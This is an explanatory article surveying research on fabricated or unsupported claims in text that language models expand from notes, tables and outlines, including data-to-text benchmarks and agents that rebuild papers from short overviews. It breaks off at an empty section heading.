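# Fabricated content in text that AI models expand from notes, outlines and data

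## What does a model have to add when it turns notes into prose?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can turn short material into finished text, such as a doctor's notes into a letter or a table of results into a news item. The material the model works from is the source, and a task whose output is longer or more detailed than its source is an expansion. The output usually contains statements that are not in the source. Some follow from the source or are common knowledge. Others are fabrications, such as a date, a quotation or a whole conversation that the model made up.

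### A report from four notes

Suppose that an engineer types these notes on a phone and asks a model for a 150-word report:

> Tues, site visit. Pump 3 leaking. Part ordered. Call supplier Fri.

An imaginary but plausible result, exactly 150 words long, might run:

> Below is a short account of the recent site visit, the fault on Pump 3 and the next steps. The visit took place on Tuesday. At the time of the visit, Pump 3 was leaking. The leak was coming from the shaft seal, and about two litres of water had collected on the floor beneath the unit. Worn seals are a common cause of leaks in pumps, and a leak of this kind usually gets worse if nobody attends to it. I informed the site manager, who agreed to run the pump at reduced load for the time being. A part for Pump 3 is now on order. I will call the supplier on Friday to confirm the delivery date. It is important to deal with matters of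 this kind promptly and to keep all parties informed as the situation develops, so that everyone has a clear picture of progress.

A claim is one statement that somebody could check as true or false by itself. On a coarse count the report contains twelve.

| Kind of claim | Claims in the pump report | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Restated | The visit was on Tuesday; Pump 3 was leaking; a part is on order; the engineer will call the supplier on Friday | 4 |
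| Inferred from the notes | The part is for Pump 3; the call is about delivery | 2 |
| General background | Worn seals are a common cause of leaks; such leaks usually get worse | 2 |
| Invented particulars | The leak was at the shaft seal; there were two litres of water on the floor; the engineer informed the site manager; the manager agreed to a reduced load | 4 |

The opening sentence only repeats what comes later, and the closing one contains no claim that anyone could check. Together they are 49 words, about a third of the report.

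A model can strengthen a claim even when it is only restating it. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested how two models answer questions from reference notes, and found cases where a model turned "many job sites prohibit bots" into an unqualified "no". In the pump report, the equivalent mistake would be to write that the part is on its way when the engineer noted only that it had been ordered.

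The inference that the part is for Pump 3 is stronger than the one about the purpose of the call. Almost any reader of the notes would conclude that the part is for Pump 3, but the engineer may be calling to dispute an invoice. Researchers disagree about how probable an inference has to be before the source supports it. Some inferences are beyond dispute. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a model that correctly wrote of three fugitives after reading a news article that never stated the number but gave enough information to work it out.

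Added background can help readers. *Elaborative Simplification* (2020) treats added explanations as a goal in their own right, because language learners and other readers benefit when a text explains concepts that the original left unexplained. The background in the pump report, however, is misleading. Worn seals often cause leaks, so a checker who took the claims one at a time would pass the sentence that says so. But in context, that sentence makes the invented shaft seal more believable and suggests that this one was worn.

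The last four claims are invented particulars because they are specific and have no basis in the notes or in anything the model could know. *RECON* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, used a model to turn lists of facts into police reports, clinical incident reports and similar documents. Its prompt forbids the model to introduce names of venues or businesses, exact times, sums of money, identifiers, quoted speech, telephone numbers or addresses. The ban suggests that models tend to add such details, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

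### The arithmetic of length

The notes contain 4 claims. Suppose a report contains 8 claims per 100 words. A 150-word report would then contain 12, so the model would have to add 8 that aren't in the notes, unless it repeated itself or padded the prose. In general, when a model expands a source with *n* claims into *L* words at *d* claims per 100 words, it has to add *dL*/100 − *n* claims.

The weak point in this sum is *d*, because it depends on how finely one counts facts. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people split model-written biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Biographies from InstructGPT averaged 26.3 facts in 110.6 words, those from ChatGPT 34.7 in 154.5 and those from the search-based PerplexityAI 40.8 in 151.0. That is 22 to 27 facts per 100 words, so a *d* of eight is cautious. Counting the notes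 by the same finer rule makes the site visit on Tuesday two facts and the Friday call two more, and raises the notes' total to 6. At 24 facts per 100 words, the report holds 36, so the shortfall grows from 8 to 30.

A coarser rule for counting claims gives smaller numbers. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) counted only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. In GPT-4's text, they found 2.08 such claims per sentence in biographies, 0.92 in replies to everyday chat prompts and 0.03 in stories. The nine-sentence pump report would contain about 19 claims at the biography rate, 15 more than the notes, and about 8 at the chat rate, only 4 more.

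Padding lowers the density further. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) presents Claimify, a tool that extracts claims from text. After splitting the text, it first sets aside sentences with no verifiable content, which would include the last sentence of the pump report. A model can therefore reach a word count without inventing anything by adding such sentences, if the user accepts platitudes.

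Even without padding, a model can handle a shortfall without fabricating. In the example, inference and background fill half of it. A shorter text would avoid the problem. At 8 claims per 100 words, the notes suffice for 50 words, and all four claims fit into twenty ("On Tuesday's site visit, Pump 3 was leaking. A part is on order. I will call the supplier on Friday."). The model could also ask the engineer what else happened. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which five open-weight models, which anyone can download, received questions that lacked a necessary piece of information. They asked for clarification in about a third of cases and otherwise guessed, with lower accuracy and in wording no more tentative than usual.

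Instructions make a large difference, at least for questions. Mohammadi gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. Without an instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama on 90%. A claim could be true and still count as unsupported. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and admit any gaps cut the rates to 0% and 6%. A language model graded the answers, and a stronger grader put the last two rates at 2% and 9%. This was a pilot with 30 cases, but it is good evidence that models can stop filling gaps when told to. It is weaker evidence about expansion, because nobody had asked these models for a set length. Stopping when the material runs out is a proper way to answer a question, but it can leave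 a 150-word report far too short.

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested whether the format of the answer alone can lead a model to invent content, keeping the input and the question the same. One input described a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies but didn't include the text of any reply, and the question was how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of 40 trials when it answered in free prose, and in all 40 when it had to fill in a form with compulsory fields. When every field also allowed the answer "insufficient evidence", it never invented one. The smaller open-weight models invented a reaction in 65% to 100% of their prose answers.

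A word count is somewhat like a compulsory field, but it should put less pressure on a model to invent details than a fixed menu does, because a report is free text and the model can write that the notes do not cover the cause of the leak. Usman also gave GPT-5.5 a support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 trials, the model invented the customer's mood, which it had to pick from a fixed menu. It never invented the customer's words, because the field for a quotation took free text and the model could write that no quote was available.

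### True and still unfaithful

Faithfulness is an output's agreement with its source, and factuality is its agreement with the world. Suppose the model guessed that the leak was at the shaft seal, and it was. The sentence is factual but unfaithful, because nothing in the notes supports it. If the engineer misread a label and the leaking machine was Pump 2, a report that repeats "Pump 3" is faithful but wrong. An unsupported addition is any claim that the source neither contains nor implies, including a lucky guess or a correct remark about worn seals.

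Researchers on text generation have long sorted errors by their relation to the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguished intrinsic errors, which misrepresent material in the source, from extrinsic errors, which add material that is not there. It did not count paraphrase, or anything a reader could infer from the document, as an error. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave the definitions that became standard. An intrinsic error contradicts the source, while an extrinsic error can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. In the survey's example, an article says that the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019 and that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun. A summary that dates the approval to 2021 contains an intrinsic error, and a summary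 that adds that China has started trials contains an extrinsic one.

Every fault in the pump report is extrinsic, as one would expect with only four short notes as the source. The notes contain little that the model could contradict, and the model has to add a great deal to turn them into a report.

Maynez and colleagues also found extrinsic additions that were true. One BBC article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London did not mention the year of the election, but a model and the journalist who wrote the BBC's own summary both correctly added 2016. Annotators marked extrinsic material in 73% of the summaries by BBC journalists, about as often as in those by the models. The journalists knew the story, so their additions were presumably correct, whereas more than 90% of the models' extrinsic additions were wrong. These error rates are out of date, because the systems were far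 weaker than those of 2026, but the comparison still applies to notes. An engineer who wrote up the visit by hand would also add details, but would draw them from memory of the visit, which the model does not have.

The meanings of these terms have since changed. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the user's input or lacks support in it. The invented shaft seal, extrinsic on the older definition, could be intrinsic on this one. "Hallucination" is used even more loosely. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) write in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that early work on language used it for unfaithfulness to a source, and later authors extended it to errors about the world, faulty logic and failures to follow instructions. In a study they cite, about 40% of researchers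 preferred the word "fabrication". Readers can therefore learn very little from a "hallucination rate" unless they know what the output had to agree with.

### What there is to check against

In summarising, the source normally contains everything the writer needs. The writer selects and compresses, and a checker who doubts a sentence can look back at the document. In question answering there may be no source, so the checker looks the answer up. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which these two standards conflict. A model is given the sentence that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. If it replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, a summarisation researcher may call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a question-answering researcher may call it correct.

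They propose that every evaluation specify its "reference world", the body of facts that determines what is true. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and only false claims are hallucinations. This scheme is awkward to apply to expansion. If the reference world is the notes, the claim about two litres of water is unknown, so it doesn't count as a hallucination. If the reference world is the site on Tuesday, the claim is very probably false, but only the engineer is in a position to say so.

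The task categories in *HAD* raise a similar difficulty. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models to detect hallucinations and sorted writing tasks by what the writer may do with the input. Story writing belongs to "information expansion", where the writer is supposed to add detail, while paraphrasing and writing up data belong to "information alignment", where the writer may add nothing. "Baseless information" counts as an error only in tasks that demand strict adherence to the given material. The engineer wants a text that is longer than the notes but adheres strictly to them, and a request for "a 150-word report" does not make the second requirement explicit.

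### Why the additions are easy to overlook

Anyone who asks a model to turn eleven words of notes into 150 is asking for added detail. Tests of expansion have tended to reward such detail, and by their standards the shaft seal and the two litres of water would be improvements. In *LCFO*, Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2024) define "summary expansion" as the reverse of summarising. The model receives a summary and writes a document five, ten or twenty times as long. Their raters scored summaries on attribution, meaning whether the content could be traced to the source. They scored expansions on qualities such as richness of detail and creativity, but not on attribution. The team left fact-dense subjects out of the human evaluation of expansions because a model might hallucinate facts. *A Benchmark for Text Expansion* (2023) sets models the task of inserting modifiers that make a text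 "more concrete and vivid", and acknowledges that the evaluation involves no factual checking.

The model also writes its additions in the engineer's voice. A supervisor who reads "I informed the site manager" will take it as the engineer's own account and has no reason to suspect that a model added it. Ji and colleagues observe that hallucinated text seems to be based on real context and is hard to spot at first glance. The invented sentences appear among sentences based on the notes and match them in tone and confidence.

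Careful reading doesn't always settle whether a passage is supported, even with the source to hand. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) asked eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, to mark unsupported passages in summaries. The annotators had the original text and a tool that highlighted the sentences most similar to whatever they selected. Agreement in the first round was sometimes as low as zero, but it rose considerably after they discussed their differences. The summaries were deliberately hard cases on which automatic detectors had disagreed, so ordinary summaries should be easier.

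But those annotators had everything they needed on the page. Nobody can look up whether the site manager agreed to run Pump 3 at reduced load, and a second model given the same four notes can establish only that they don't mention it. The engineer knows whether it happened, but will notice the claim only by reading the report closely before sending it. If the claim stays in, the supervisor has no way to tell from the report that it was added, and may decide because of it that the pump can safely wait until the part arrives.

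## What has turning data into text shown about unsupported additions?

Data-to-text generation, the writing of prose from a table, a database record or a list of facts, produces text that is easier to check than the pump report. The entries in the source are separate and explicit, so a checker can compare each statement with the cells behind it. Take two rows from a Wikipedia table about the German sprinter Gabriele Becker:

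| Year | Competition | Position | Event | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | World Championships | 7th (quarter-finals) | 100 m | 11.54 |
| 1995 | World Championships | 3rd | 4x100 m relay | 43.01 |

*ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of tables and matching sentences in which annotators deleted phrases that the table didn't support. For example, a good sentence for the rows of one table is "Gabriele Becker competed at the 1995 World Championships both individually and in the relay." Wikipedia's longer sentence began with Becker's victory in the German under-23 championship over 100 metres, which is not in the table. Earlier collections had kept such phrases, and models trained on those collections learned to add facts that weren't in the data.

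### Writers who knew more than the table

Before large language models, researchers usually trained a system for this task on data paired with a reference, a text for the system to imitate. They also scored the system by how closely its output resembled the references. Both steps assume that the reference contains only what a writer could get from the data.

In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) introduced RotoWire, a dataset that pairs about 4,900 professional reports of NBA basketball games with each game's statistics, which average 628 entries. To test accuracy, they trained a program to extract statements such as "Miami Heat, 95, points" from a report and checked each one against the statistics. In the journalists' reports, 92% of the extracted statements matched. The figure was 71% for the best neural model and 99% for a simple template with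 blanks for names and numbers.

The 92% overstates how closely the journalists kept to the statistics, because the extraction program looked only for the kinds of fact that the tables contain. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (Wang, 2020) found that only about 60% of the reports' content could be traced to the tables. Of 157 unsupported statements from 30 reports, about 44% concerned the history of a player or team, such as a winning streak, and 21% concerned the schedule. The rest described moments in the game, combined several players' figures or drew conclusions from them. One report mentioned that Dwight Howard had just missed 11 games with a knee injury. The journalist knew this from following the team, but the tables have no data about injuries, so a model trained on the report learns only that basketball reports mention them.

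In an example from Wang, a model produced a sentence that reads like a journalist's but has invented content. The model wrote that the Houston Rockets had been eight points down at half-time and had gone on "to seal the victory on the road", but the Rockets were playing at home.

Wiseman and colleagues had found the same mismatch in a second collection of 10,900 reports written by fans. Their models did very badly on it, and they thought this was partly because many of the reports focused on information that wasn't in the statistics. They then concentrated on RotoWire, whose reports seemed cleaner.

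Wikipedia biographies were no better. WikiBio, a dataset of about 728,000 examples, pairs the fact box of a biography with the article's opening sentence. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, had three crowd workers judge each example they checked, and by majority vote 62% of the sentences contained information that a reader could not infer from the box. The workers agreed only moderately, because they differed over what one can reasonably infer, so 62% is a rough estimate.

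The extra material also distorted the scoring. The standard measure, BLEU, counts the words and short phrases that a generated text shares with the reference. Dhingra and colleagues illustrate the effect with Michael Dahlquist, whom Wikipedia describes as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm. The fact box gives his birthplace as Seattle but doesn't name the band. They scored three possible sentences with BLEU and with a measure of their own, PARENT:

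| Description of Dahlquist | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| A drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| A drummer | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| A drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The false sentence gets the highest BLEU score because, like the reference, it names a band. A developer who chose models by BLEU could therefore pick the model that fabricates the most.

PARENT compares the generated text with the table as well as with the reference. It divides the text into phrases of one to four words and gives full credit to any phrase that occurs in the reference. In the simpler of its two versions, any other phrase *g* earns

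*w*(*g*) = (words of *g* that occur in the table) / (words in *g*).

The phrase "from Seattle" therefore gets half credit because "Seattle" is in the table and "from" is not, while "Grateful Dead" gets none. The average credit is the text's precision. PARENT also measures recall, the share of the reference and the table that the text covers. Recall gives no weight to reference words that the table doesn't support, so a model isn't penalized for leaving out Silkworm.

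When Dhingra and colleagues compared four different kinds of system, PARENT's scores correlated at 0.91 with human preferences, compared with 0.55 for BLEU. They had told the raters to treat any information from outside the table as a fault, even if it was true and valuable. Under this instruction, the raters preferred the best model's sentences to Wikipedia's.

PARENT gives full credit to phrases that appear in the reference because Dhingra and colleagues thought it very unlikely that a system would write "Silkworm" if the name wasn't in the table. That assumption is less safe now, because a large language model trained on Wikipedia may well produce the name from memory. PARENT would then reward an unsupported addition.

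### Clean references and unfaithful models

Parikh and colleagues cleaned the reference sentences. Their annotators highlighted the table cells that supported a Wikipedia sentence, deleted every phrase without support, replaced pronouns with names and repaired the grammar. Much of the Wikipedia text evidently went beyond what the tables contained. The annotators found no support in the table for 30% of the candidate sentences. They shortened 85% of the others, and the average length fell from 26.6 words and punctuation marks to 15.9.

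Models trained on about 120,000 of these cleaned pairs still made unsupported claims. Raters checked 500 sentences from each of the two best models and counted a sentence as faithful only if the table or one of the references supported every part of it. They judged 76% and 74% of the models' sentences faithful, compared with 94% of the human references.

Not all of the failures were additions. One model contradicted its table by writing that the rugby team Western Province had won a match 17–6, when it had lost by that score. Some errors also came from the inputs. *ToTTo* gives a model a few highlighted cells to describe, and the annotators did not always highlight the ones the sentence needed. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024) aims to reduce errors by correcting such inputs. Still, a gap of about 18 points between models and human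 writers is large for sentences of around 17 words, and noisy references cannot account for it.

### From entailment to marked words

PARENT compares words, so it can't recognise a paraphrase. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) compared meanings instead, using a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another (entailment), contradicts it or does neither.

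In their example, the data contain two facts about a place called Blue Spice: it is a pub, and it is in the riverside area. The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." A simple template turns each fact into a sentence, and the check then runs in both directions:

1. From text to data. Does each fact follow from the text? The model gives the riverside fact a 97% probability of entailment and the pub only 4%, so the text has omitted the pub.
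2. From data to text. Does the text follow from all the facts together? The probability of entailment is 11%, so the text contains something that the data do not support, in this case the remark about children.

On restaurant descriptions, the method agreed with a hand-built checking script in 93% of cases. On WebNLG, a more varied collection of facts and matching sentences, it agreed with crowd workers' ratings in more than 75%. Dušek and Kasner re-examined 100 of the WebNLG disagreements and judged their method right in 42. On restaurant descriptions, its accuracy was 98% for the output of an older text-generation system but 70% for text written by people, which suggested that it might also be less accurate on the freer prose of later models.

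The method also gives one result for a whole text, so it does not show where the problem is. It does not reliably distinguish additions from contradictions either. In the Blue Spice example, the model assigned a 72% probability to contradiction, although neither fact is about children.

Span annotation solves both problems, at least in principle. A person or a judge model marks the exact words that are wrong and assigns each mark a category. In a standard example, the data contain two facts about Aditi Bhagwat: she is a television actor, and she was born on 18 January 1981. The generated text gives the year as 1991 and says that she "used to be a popular Indian television actor". The year is incorrect because it contradicts the data. "Popular" and "Indian" are not checkable because the data mention neither, and "used to be" is misleading because it suggests she has died. In the terms used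 for expansion, an incorrect span is a contradiction and a span that is not checkable is an unsupported addition.

Until recently, only people and specially trained models marked spans of text like this. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared general-purpose language models with experts and skilled crowd workers on tasks that included data-to-text generation and machine translation. They argue that once texts are good, developers can rarely learn from a single score what to improve. Marked spans show them what to improve, but annotators have to agree on the categories and boundaries, and they often disagree.

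### Models that never studied the references

Large language models can write up a table on request without special training on RotoWire or WikiBio, but they still make unsupported additions. This suggests that the additions don't come only from imitating the references in those datasets. In 2023, *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs* reported that when models wrote sentences from triples, which are facts in the form subject, relation and object, the text was very likely to contain information from outside the triples. The study attributed this to models connecting the facts in the prompt with others stored from training. It warned that larger models might not fix the problem.

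In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) tested three open models, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, each with about seven billion parameters. The models wrote from new data collected from public sources: weather forecasts, phone specifications, ice hockey results, health statistics and facts from Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia. There were no reference texts, so human annotators and GPT-4 checked each output against its input. The prose was fluent, but both found at least one error of meaning in more than 80% of the outputs. According to the lecture slides *Finding Errors in LLM Outputs*, the outputs averaged more than three errors each, newer models do better, and models do worse in languages other than English. These counts combine additions with contradictions, so they don't show how much the models invented.

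Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, gave six models the records of 1,033 restaurants and nightlife venues from the review site Yelp and asked for an objective overview of each. A record listed features such as parking, WiFi and outdoor seating, along with up to three customer reviews. Two annotators independently marked any text that contradicted the record or had no basis in it, and a third reviewed the overview if they differed considerably. Of the 6,198 overviews, 68.6% contained at least one marked passage. About 30% of the same models' news summaries and answers to questions did.

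The rates varied widely between models. Annotators marked at least one span in 26% of GPT-3.5's overviews and 28% of GPT-4's, compared with 84% to 95% for the four open models, from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. All six models are now long out of date. The annotators also applied a strict standard. If a model wrote that a restaurant took credit cards and the record did not mention payment, they marked the claim even though it might be true.

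Some records had empty fields, and several models treated these as a "no". A blank entry for WiFi, for example, could become a statement that the restaurant had none. Niu and colleagues counted this as baseless information and gave it its own label. Journalists' habit of adding background doesn't explain this kind of error.

A shortage of material doesn't explain these errors either. Unlike the engineer's four notes, the Yelp records were on average more than twice as long as the text the models wrote from them. Niu and colleagues divided the records into thirds by length and found almost no difference, with 1.51 marked spans per overview for the shortest third, 1.48 for the middle and 1.49 for the longest. This is not a full test of scarcity, because every record had the same fields and mainly the reviews varied, but it shows that models add unsupported claims even when they have plenty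 to write about.

### Fewer contradictions, nearly as many additions

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, August 2026) tested newer models on Kasner and Dušek's five kinds of data: several sizes of the open model Qwen3, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. GPT-5.1 marked the errors. The table gives the average number of marked spans per output when the models worked from a prompt alone. "Other" covers faults such as repetition and irrelevant remarks.

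| Model | Incorrect | Not checkable | Misleading | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 1.54 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

GPT-4.1 contradicted the data about a tenth as often as the smallest model, but it added nearly as many claims that the data could not confirm. Such claims made up 23% of the smallest model's errors and 69% of GPT-4.1's. Greater ability evidently helps a model read a table correctly but does much less to stop it from adding unconfirmed claims. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

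The exact error counts are less reliable than the overall pattern. For GPT-4.1, the results for the five kinds of data average 0.57 errors per output, but the breakdown by error type adds up to 0.68, so one of the two figures is wrong. The choice of judge matters more. On a sample of 240 outputs from four systems, GPT-5.1 marked 80 spans as not checkable, while Gemini 2.5 Pro marked only 25. Gemini found more contradictions, 371 against 284. The two judges largely agreed about which systems added more, but hardly at all about which individual outputs contained an addition.

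Three members of the research team marked the same 240 outputs by hand. They agreed fairly well on how many incorrect and uncheckable spans each output had, but hardly at all on how many misleading ones. The "misleading" column is therefore weak evidence about the models. That column should capture additions like the remark about worn seals in the pump report.

The type of error also varied with the data. GPT-5.1 marked 204 spans in the sample's weather forecasts, 167 of them as incorrect. A weather record contains thousands of words and numbers, and a model can easily misread or misquote some of them. The Wikidata records are short lists of facts, much closer to the engineer's notes, and the errors in their outputs were mostly additions. On the full Wikidata test, 29% of the outputs from the largest Qwen3 model contained an uncheckable span and only 4% contained an incorrect one. For GPT-4.1,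 the figures were 11% and 0%. A rate of 11% is low, but these texts were only about a sentence or two long, and nobody had asked for more words than the facts could fill.

Researchers who need strict faithfulness now ask for it in the prompt. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (September 2026), which studies data that conflict with what a model has learned, tells the model to use only the given facts and not to "infer, assume, embellish, or generalize" beyond them. This is stricter than the rule for *ToTTo*, whose annotators accepted anything that followed logically from the table, so the same inference could pass under *ToTTo*'s rule and fail under this one.

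### How far noisy references explain the additions

Wang removed the unsupported passages from RotoWire's basketball reports and retrained three existing models on the cleaned versions, changing nothing else. The share of extracted statements that matched the statistics rose by 2.7 percentage points on average, and from 75% to 80% for the simplest model. The unsupported passages had therefore made the models less accurate, even about numbers that the tables did contain. Wang's explanation is that unsupported numbers in the training texts make it harder for a model to learn when to copy a figure from the table. But most of the errors remained after the cleaning.

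The effect persists in modern models. Song and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 separately on three collections and tested each version on the same five kinds of data. Without extra training, the model made 1.02 errors of all types per output. Training on WebNLG, whose references people wrote to match the facts, cut this to 0.61. Training on KELM-Q1, whose references were matched to the facts by a less reliable automatic process, raised it to 2.00, nearly double the original rate. KELM-Q1 also has fewer than half as many examples, which may have contributed to the difference. Training on the third collection, of restaurant descriptions, left the rate almost unchanged at 1.04, but the model left out more of the important content.

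Noisy references don't explain why a model adds facts when its training pairs were clean, or when it had none. Memory is the most likely cause, and *ToTTo* contains an early hint of it. Parikh and colleagues tested two versions of one model, one given its initial general training on books alone and the other on books and Wikipedia. On unfamiliar kinds of table, raters found 74% of the books-only version's sentences faithful, compared with 67% of the other version's. Wikipedia contains the original, uncleaned sentences, so the second version had already been trained on facts that annotators deleted when they cleaned the references.

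Large language models learn from far more text of this kind. People who write sports reports, biographies and product reviews know more than any table would show, and a model that has learned how such texts usually read will tend to supply the usual details. If this explanation is right, the problem of noisy references persisted after researchers stopped training on RotoWire because general training data are full of the same mismatch. None of these experiments tests the idea directly, and it doesn't fit the empty WiFi field well, since there the model misread the absence of data.

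Training can reduce the additions considerably, whatever their cause. After training on WebNLG, the largest Qwen3 model produced 0.08 uncheckable spans per output, down from 0.35. The same training raised the smallest model's figure from 0.53 to 0.70, and its weather forecasts grew to about six times their former length. When Song and colleagues instead trained the small model on texts by the large one, the figure fell to 0.05. The resulting prose is plain. Given six entries about China's Qin dynasty, the small model restated five in three short sentences and left out the sixth, the name of a Wikipedia category.

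## How much is invented when an outline becomes a long document?

A model has far more room to add claims in a research paper than in a sentence or two about Wikidata facts. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write whole papers from overviews of about a page. Each overview came from a published paper withheld from the agents. Unlike the supervisor who reads the pump report, the team could check an agent's additions against the original.

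### Rebuilding 51 papers

The 51 papers come from leading conferences, mostly in machine learning and computer vision. Of these, 32 propose a new method, 12 introduce a new benchmark and 7 do both. GPT-5 wrote an overview of each paper's motivation, method and main results, averaging 463 words, and the team checked that each overview contained enough to rebuild the paper. The agents also received the original's tables, figures and section headings, a bibliography with abstracts and, if available, the code.

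Coding agents, programs in which a language model reads and edits files by itself, wrote the papers. Anthropic's Claude Code ran on either Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex ran on either GPT-5 or GPT-5.4. A fifth set-up used a team of Claude agents. The instructions set a number of pages and asked for a "complete, coherent, and scientifically accurate paper", but did not cover what to do if the material lacked a detail. If a draft missed the page target, the agent received another prompt to lengthen or shorten it.

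The team then checked each finished paper in four steps:

1. GPT-5.4 reads one section of the agent's paper alongside the whole original and lists every claim that someone could verify, such as a number, a result or a step in the method. It skips the conclusion.
2. It sorts the claims into three groups. A claim is *supported* if the original states it or it follows from the original. It is *contradictory* if it conflicts with specific information in the original. It is *neutral* if it is a reasonable statement that the original neither contains nor contradicts.
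3. It grades each contradiction as major or minor. Wrong numbers, fabricated results and wrong descriptions of the method are major, while loose wording and overly strong generalisations are minor.
4. Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6, rechecks every contradiction against the original's text, tables, figures and code, and moves false alarms into one of the other two groups.

The team's "hallucination" count is the number of major contradictions left after the fourth step.

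A claim counts as contradictory here if it conflicts with the original paper, rather than with the material the agent worked from. Suppose that material gives no learning rate (a setting that controls how fast an optimisation proceeds) and the agent makes one up. The claim is contradictory if the number is wrong, supported if it happens to be right, and neutral if the paper gives no learning rate either. The agent invented the number in all three cases, but only the wrong guess adds to the count of contradictions. The count also includes cases where the agent misread correct information.

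### Errors gather in the method

The table gives the average number of major contradictions per paper. The last column is a presentation score from 1 to 5, which GPT-5.4 assigned by judging how well each section covered a list of points from the original.

| Agent and model | Method section | Experiments section | Whole paper | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 12.0 | 3.49 |
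| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 3.86 |
| Claude Code team, Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 9.8 | 3.82 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 10.2 | 3.26 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.59 |

The method and experiments sections contain roughly 70% to 85% of the contradictions, while the abstract and introduction together average at most one. An agent can write the abstract and introduction largely from the overview, but a method section needs settings, formulas and definitions that don't fit into a 463-word overview. Claude Code cited 3.5 works per paper that were not in the bibliography it had received when it used Sonnet 4, and 0.2 when it used Sonnet 4.6. Codex cited no such works with either model.

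Two annotated examples show these errors in rebuilt versions of a paper about PINO, a method that animates groups of people by repeatedly applying a model that can handle only two people. The version by Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 has 13 major contradictions. It gives a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.003, and 50 optimisation steps instead of 100. It makes every newcomer to the group interact with person 1, whereas in the original a newcomer can interact with any earlier member. It also includes a penalty for people who stand too far apart, which is marked as nonexistent in the annotation. None of these errors would look odd to a reader who doesn't have the original.

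Codex with GPT-5.4 rebuilt the same paper with three major contradictions. It gave the correct 100 steps and wrote that it was following the released code. Claude Code had the same material, so its wrong number of steps probably did not come from a gap in the source. Codex also wrote that the code has an optional maximum distance between people. If that is right, Claude Code may have taken its "nonexistent" penalty from the code. The claim would then be faithful to the source, although it conflicts with the published paper.

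The Claude Code version also reports running times of about 90 seconds for two people and roughly six minutes for five on a particular graphics processor. None of the 13 annotations concerns these figures. The original may confirm them, the check may have missed them, or the original may give no running times, which would make the figures neutral. In that last case, a paragraph of invented measurements would add nothing to the count.

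This is the main reason to read the counts as low estimates of what the agents added. The sorting produces totals for neutral claims, but the main results cover only major contradictions. The results also omit the total number of claims, so readers can't convert the 10.4 contradictions into an error rate.

Miyai and colleagues manually checked 97 of the contradictions the method found and judged 96% of them to be genuine contradictions or fabrications. They did not measure how many errors the method misses, because finding every error in a paper would take too much work.

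Claude Code wrote better-presented papers, while Codex with GPT-5.4 wrote more accurate ones, which Miyai and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between presentation and accuracy. This isn't a general rule, since GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5 on both measures. The scoring method may also contribute to the apparent trade-off. The model that scores presentation is given the list of expected points but not the original paper, and it lowers the score for missing details. An agent that fills a gap with a plausible guess may therefore score higher on presentation than one that leaves the detail out.

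The test dates from April 2026, and both companies have since released newer models. The newer models' counts can't be predicted from these results, because the count fell by about 70% from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 but by only 13% from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6.

### What a longer overview changes

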